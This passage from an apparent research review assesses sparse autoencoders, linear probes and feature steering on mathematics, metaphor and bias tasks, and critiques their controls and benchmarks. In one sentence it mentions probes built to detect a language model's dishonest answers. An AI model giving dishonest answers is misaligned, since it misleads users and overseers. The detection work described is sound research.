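Better SAEs could close the gap, but there is little evidence of this so far. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer designs did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant.

*SynthSAEBench* (2026) tests SAEs on artificial activations whose true features are known. Missing concepts might explain the SAE results on harmful requests, but they can't explain the results here. The best SAE, of a recent type called Matryoshka, reached an F1 of about 0.88 in identifying when true features were present, while logistic regression on the activations averaged 0.974. An SAE can therefore miss concepts that are certainly there. The regression had well over a million labelled examples and covered only the 4,096 most common features, so the result doesn't show how the methods compare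 when labels are few.

Tyagi and Heimersheim studied probes for detecting spam emails and a model's dishonest answers under a realistic kind of scarcity, with one to ten positive examples and many negative ones. For the five best types of probe, using all the available negative examples instead of only as many as there were positives raised AUC by an average of 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on dishonesty. Having a language model write extra positive examples helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones. Changing the training data can therefore improve a probe considerably when positive examples are scarce. On spam text messages, however, the extra negative examples raised AUC by only 0.012 and reduced the share of spam caught at a low rate of false alarms.

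### A linear probe for metaphors

Deciding whether a verb is metaphorical is also a classification task, so anyone with access to Llama's activations can train a linear probe to do it. Wang and colleagues didn't try this. Their method, in which GPT-4 adds notes, needs no labelled metaphors, so a fair comparison would test the probe with different numbers of labels, such as 20, 50 and 200.

The probe should use activations from a token after the verb, or from the whole sentence, because a model like Llama computes each activation only from the current token and earlier ones. In "The champagne flowed at the wedding", for example, the activation on "flowed" can't reflect the last three words. All the sentences with a given verb should also go into the same set, either training or test. Otherwise the probe could score well by memorising which verbs are usually metaphorical.

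An SAE probe trained on the same sentences would show whether the features add anything. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a control that would help here, a probe on 20 active features picked at random. If random features did as well as selected ones, there would be no reason to credit the selected features' labels.

If a linear probe with 50 labels did better than Llama with GPT-4's notes, someone who only wanted to find metaphors would have little use for the features or the notes. That result would also suggest that Llama's activations already distinguish literal from metaphorical uses of many verbs that Llama gets wrong when asked. Misreading would then be a less likely explanation for those errors, but still a possible one, because a probe can find information that the model doesn't use, as Lamsiyah and colleagues point out.

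## Whether gains carry over to other tasks and models

A gain can carry over in several senses. A procedure carries over if researchers can repeat it on a new task, finding new features each time. A feature carries over if it is found on one task and helps on another. The living-room feature did not help on French text. An SAE carries over if researchers can train it on one model or dataset and use it with another.

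Wang, Loakman and colleagues report gains on both mathematics and metaphors with their rewriting method. These gains could show only that the procedure carries over, because the researchers looked up new features for every symbol and word and trained a separate SAE for each model.

### One feature on three benchmarks

In *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested whether features carry over. They gave each model 1,000 GSM8K training problems with two prompts, a direct one that told it to answer without explanations and one that asked for chain of thought. They shortlisted the features whose strength at the start of the answer differed most between the prompts, then steered the model with each one alone to see which helped.

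They chose the layer, features and strength on validation data and kept them fixed for every benchmark. The two Llama models needed one feature each, the Qwen models five and the Gemma models ten. They steered only the first step of the answer, whereas Fang and colleagues kept adding a feature's direction as the model generated text.

The benchmarks were the GSM8K test set, GPQA Diamond and a logic task from BIG-Bench Hard, in which the model works out the order of three objects from clues. Each cell gives the accuracy with the direct prompt, the direct prompt plus steering, and the chain-of-thought prompt. The last row gives results for the distilled Llama from the earlier steering studies.

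| Direct / steered / chain of thought (%) | GSM8K | Logic task | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.5 / 73.3 / 79.3 | 50.8 / 61.6 / 77.2 | 28.7 / 28.2 / 20.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 46.7 / 88.8 / 96.1 | 94.0 / 93.6 / 100.0 | 41.9 / 44.9 / 19.7 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 7.9 / 60.6 / 59.7 | 39.6 / 66.4 / 82.8 | 26.7 / 24.7 / 15.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 34.5 / 60.0 / 61.1 | 83.2 / 88.4 / 98.8 | 32.8 / 27.7 / 18.8 |
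| Gemma 3 4B | 8.4 / 74.0 / 78.1 | 59.6 / 65.6 / 50.0 | 30.8 / 21.7 / 26.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 18.2 / 70.9 / 92.7 | 86.4 / 95.6 / 95.2 | 32.3 / 33.3 / 24.4 |
| Distilled Llama 8B | 36.8 / 74.8 / 77.4 | 41.6 / 96.4 / 98.4 | 34.3 / 41.4 / 42.9 |

The GSM8K gains of 25.5 to 65.6 points are far larger than those in the other steering studies, mainly because the baseline prompt forbids the model to explain. Asking for chain of thought worked better than steering for six of the seven models.

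The features did carry over to the logic task, where steering raised six of the seven scores. A simple way to measure how well is to ask how much of chain of thought's gain the steering recovered:

share recovered = (steered − direct) / (chain of thought − direct)

For Llama 3.1 8B, the share is 0.89 on GSM8K but 0.41 on the logic task. For Qwen3 4B, it falls from 0.96 to 0.33. It falls for four of the six models where the measure makes sense and rises for the other two. (Gemma 3 4B did worse on the logic task with chain of thought than without, so there was no gain to recover.)

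On GPQA, steering lowered the score for four of the six main models. He et al. suggest that GPQA depends little on step-by-step reasoning, but a limit on answer length may be a better explanation. With chain of thought, five of the six models scored below the 25% expected from guessing. Three of these averaged 495 to 510 tokens per answer with little variation, which suggests that a limit cut many answers off. The distilled Llama averaged more than 3,500 tokens, and both steering and chain of thought raised its score. So the GPQA results don't show whether the features carry over.

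The same limit may have lowered some of the chain-of-thought scores on GSM8K. Qwen3 4B scored only 61.1% there but 98.8% on the logic task, where its answers varied much more in length. If so, the performance gap between steering and chain of thought is larger than it appears.

The choice of feature clearly mattered. Steering Llama 3.1 8B with random features averaged 26.1% on GSM8K over ten runs, compared with 73.3% for the chosen feature. Lin and colleagues found a much smaller gap between random and chosen features when they steered the distilled Llama. Steering with the mean activation difference reached 68.4%, close to the chosen feature's 73.3%, but it helped Gemma 3 4B little and Qwen3 4B almost not at all. This comparison somewhat favoured the features, because the researchers tried many features but only one mean difference per model.

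Steering also changed Llama's most likely first token from a number or symbol to "Let". Xie found that typing a suitable first word worked nearly as well as steering with a feature, so typing "Let" would have been a useful control, but He et al. didn't try it.

They did, however, steer models that already had a chain-of-thought prompt, which Xie hadn't done. On GSM8K, this raised Llama 3.1 8B from 79.3% to 84.1% and Gemma 3 4B from 78.1% to 82.8%. Each gain is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The other four main models' scores changed by between −0.1 and 1.4 points. On the logic task, Llama got only three more of the 250 questions right, and Qwen3 0.6B got 11 fewer. Gemma 3 4B rose from 50.0% to 80.8%, but its score with the chain-of-thought prompt alone had been oddly low. The extra benefit over a good prompt seems real for some models on GSM8K, but there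 is little evidence that it carries over to other models or tasks.

He et al. also repeated the search for features on GPQA and the logic task. The features from GPQA helped on GSM8K and the logic task, but not on GPQA itself. Judging from the reported overlaps, GSM8K shares five of its top 25 candidates with GPQA and four with the logic task, while GPQA and the logic task share 11. These overlaps are far larger than chance would produce with thousands of features, but most of the candidates still depend on the dataset.

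### Training a model with an SAE

Wang, Asilis and colleagues (2025), in *Resa*, use an SAE to train a model and then remove it. They first train the SAE on a source model's activations while the model processes mathematics questions and answers without worked steps. They then insert the frozen SAE into a middle layer of a target model, so that the later layers receive the rebuilt activation. Finally, they train a small set of added weights to minimise

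Loss = KL(ỹ, y)

Here y is the target model's prediction of the next token without the SAE, ỹ is its prediction with the SAE inserted, and KL measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. The target was a model with 1.5 billion parameters that DeepSeek distilled from R1. The scores are averages over six benchmarks, mostly mathematics:

| Version of the model | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
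| Original | 41.2 |
| Fine-tuned on the same questions and answers, no SAE | 39.0 |
| Trained with an SAE from a version that had reinforcement learning | 47.3 |
| Trained with an SAE from the original model itself | 48.1 |
| Trained with reinforcement learning, no SAE | 48.2 |

Wang, Asilis and colleagues conclude from the second row that the SAE is critical. But that control also uses a different loss, which trains the model to reproduce bare answers even where it would normally write its reasoning. This could easily teach it to skip steps. A closer control would keep the KL loss and replace the SAE with random noise as large as the SAE's reconstruction error.

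*Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) shows why a close control matters, since most of the gain it reports didn't require an SAE. A small network that used SAE features to correct a driving model reduced the error in the model's predicted path by 3.44%. The error still fell by 2.86% when the researchers replaced the pretrained SAE encoder with one of the same size that started from random weights and learned only from the correction task.

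The *Resa* scores are also noisy, partly because two of the six benchmarks have only 30 problems each. The headline scores come from the saved copies of the model that did best on those same benchmarks. In one run, the ten copies averaged 44.6%, but the reported score was the highest, 48.95%. Another comparison used source models that had received zero, one or ten steps of reinforcement learning, and the results were 44.7%, 48.0% and 44.4%, respectively. A single step barely changes a model, so a three-point difference may be due entirely to chance.

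Some improvement is still likely. The team tried 26 layers, and the resulting models all beat the original, although the original may have scored low by chance. It is less clear that reasoning features caused the improvement. The team counted the features in each layer that were active only on the markers around the model's reasoning. Models from the four layers with no such features averaged 47.4%, compared with 47.1% for the other 22. The researchers acknowledge that a single layer's count doesn't predict its score, but they see a similar three-peaked pattern in the counts and the scores across the layers.

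To test transfer between datasets, the researchers trained the SAE on one mathematics dataset and the added weights on four others. The resulting models had average scores of 48.6% to 49.5%. One of the four datasets contains the whole first dataset, and the other three share sources with it. To test transfer between models, the researchers trained the added weights on two Qwen models and attached them to the distilled model, which then scored 47.5% and 47.9%. All these models have the same architecture and size. The results suggest that such training can carry over between closely related datasets and models, but they are not evidence that it would work on a different kind of task or model.

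### What steering costs elsewhere

A feature that helps on one task may hurt performance on another. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) measured this on Claude 3 Sonnet with 29 features related to social biases and political views. At steering strengths between −5 and 5, the model did about as well as before on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and on questions about medical research. Beyond that range, its scores fell sharply regardless of the feature.

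Steering had unexpected effects even within the range. Raising a feature for gender bias awareness increased the model's gender bias score by 10% and its age bias score by 13%. Steering a feature for anti-abortion views changed answers about immigration more than steering an immigration feature did. In preliminary tests, prompting had side effects of a similar size, so the problem may not be specific to SAEs.

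In another early example, *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), steering improved the intended safety behaviour but made the model worse at unrelated tasks, according to Duan's *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026). There are few newer benchmark measurements of such losses. In one possible case from He et al., Gemma 3 4B fell from 30.8% to 21.7% on GPQA with features chosen on GSM8K, though the length limit may have caused the drop.

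Duan measured side effects inside four models with up to 8 billion parameters, using 300 features in each. One measure is stability, which is high if a feature changes the output in the same way in every context:

stability = average of cos(Δᵢ, Δ̄)

Here Δᵢ is the change in the model's scores for possible next tokens in context i, and Δ̄ is the average change. If steering changes two scores by (2, 0) in one context and (0, 2) in another, the average is (1, 1) and the stability is 0.71. The other measure is how many features in a later layer change noticeably, relative to the effect on the output.

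Duan then predicted each feature's stability and its effect on other features from properties such as how crowded its direction is, without steering first. On new text, the features predicted to be cleaner were better on both measures in GPT-2 small. In Pythia-70M they were reliably better only on stability, and in Llama 3.1 8B only on the effect on other features. The benefit in Gemma-2-2B was partial. The most useful predictors also differed between models, so the screening procedure carried over better than any particular rule for spotting a clean feature. Duan did not measure benchmark scores, so it is unclear how many correct answers a model would keep by using cleaner features.

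### Idioms, sarcasm and other figures of speech

Deciding whether one verb is metaphorical is a small part of understanding figurative language. Few SAE studies seem to cover idioms, sarcasm or similes, and even fewer seem to aim at improving a score. Lamsiyah and colleagues list LinguaLens, a project that uses SAEs to interpret how models handle language.

Research on idioms has used other methods. *Anatomy of an Idiom* (2025) compared a model's activations on "That was a piece of cake", "That was a slice of cake" and "That was easy", and concluded that the model had integrated the idiom's meaning by layer 4. Oh, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs*, traced how a model processes both meanings. Early parts of the model retrieve the figurative meaning and suppress the literal one. Separate pathways then favour the figurative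 and literal readings, so both remain available.

This is a problem for the rewriting method, which treats literal features as a sign of misreading. If models handle metaphors in a similar way, a feature for moving liquid could be active on "flowed" even when the model interprets the sentence about champagne correctly. Idioms are also difficult because their meaning belongs to the whole phrase, so someone has to decide which token to inspect.

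Sarcasm is even less suited to notes on single words. If someone says "Lovely weather" during a storm, for example, both words have their usual meanings. *World model inspired sarcasm reasoning with large language model agents* (2025) treats sarcasm as a mismatch between what a person says and what one would expect in the situation. Several language models assess the literal meaning, context, expectations and intention, and a small classifier combines their results. This approach doesn't use the models' activations.

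*Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) proposes using steering to make models less often use epanorthosis, a figure of speech in which a writer immediately corrects or strengthens a statement. The method, which is only a proposal, would subtract the mean activation difference between emphatic and plain paraphrases.

### Small models and old benchmarks

With rewritten questions, the best of the four models in the rewriting study solved 48.6% of the MATH problems. The 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model that Wang, Asilis and colleagues started from solved 82.6% of MATH-500, a subset of the same dataset. Someone who wanted better answers to such problems in 2025 could gain more by switching to a newer, smaller model than by rewriting questions for an older one.

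School mathematics leaves strong models even less room for improvement. In He and colleagues' 2026 results, Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from 2024, scored 96.1% on GSM8K with chain of thought. Adding steering raised this to 96.5%, or about five more problems solved. On the logic task, the model already scored 100%. The strongest models of 2026 are much more capable than this one, so gains on these benchmarks provide little evidence about whether features could help them.

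Small models may also make different mistakes from stronger ones. Phi-3 ignored a less-than sign, but a stronger model may read every symbol correctly and fail at a late step in a long argument. A feature that makes a model start to explain is less useful if the model already reasons without being asked. The distilled Llama gained a lot from steering, but only compared with a prompt that told it not to explain.

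Few tests have used larger models. Steering with features from GSM8K raised Llama 3.3 70B's GPQA score by 3 points, but that is six questions out of 198 and could easily be chance. Anthropic used a commercial model but studied bias and side effects, not gains on difficult tasks. Since SAEs for the 70B model are public, outside researchers could run a better test on problems the model solves about half the time.

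### Choosing the tasks before tuning

A convincing test would name its held-out tasks before anyone chose a feature. Researchers could develop their methods on GSM8K and single-verb metaphors, and reserve ten other tasks, including science questions, logic, idioms and sarcasm. They would publish their features, strengths and prompts, and then run the reserved tasks once. Different versions of the test would show what carries over:

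- For the feature, use the same features and strengths on every reserved task.
- For the procedure, repeat the search for features on 200 labelled examples from each new task, and score the result on other examples.
- For the SAE, use one trained on the original model with a fine-tuned version of it, and compare that with an SAE trained on the fine-tuned model.

Researchers should apply the same rules for prompts, tuning effort and length limits as in a fair single-task steering test, and add typed first words as an extra baseline. For a method like *Resa*, the random-noise control would replace steering with random features. Researchers should also run the same settings on a broad test such as MMLU to measure any loss in general performance.

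The number of tasks matters as much as the number of questions. Suppose a method has no effect, and each task's score is equally likely to rise or fall. With two tasks, both scores would rise a quarter of the time. With ten tasks, at least seven scores would rise 17% of the time, and at least nine would rise about 1% of the time. This assumes that the tasks are independent. Ten sets of arithmetic word problems are too similar to be independent, so they would provide little more evidence than one set.
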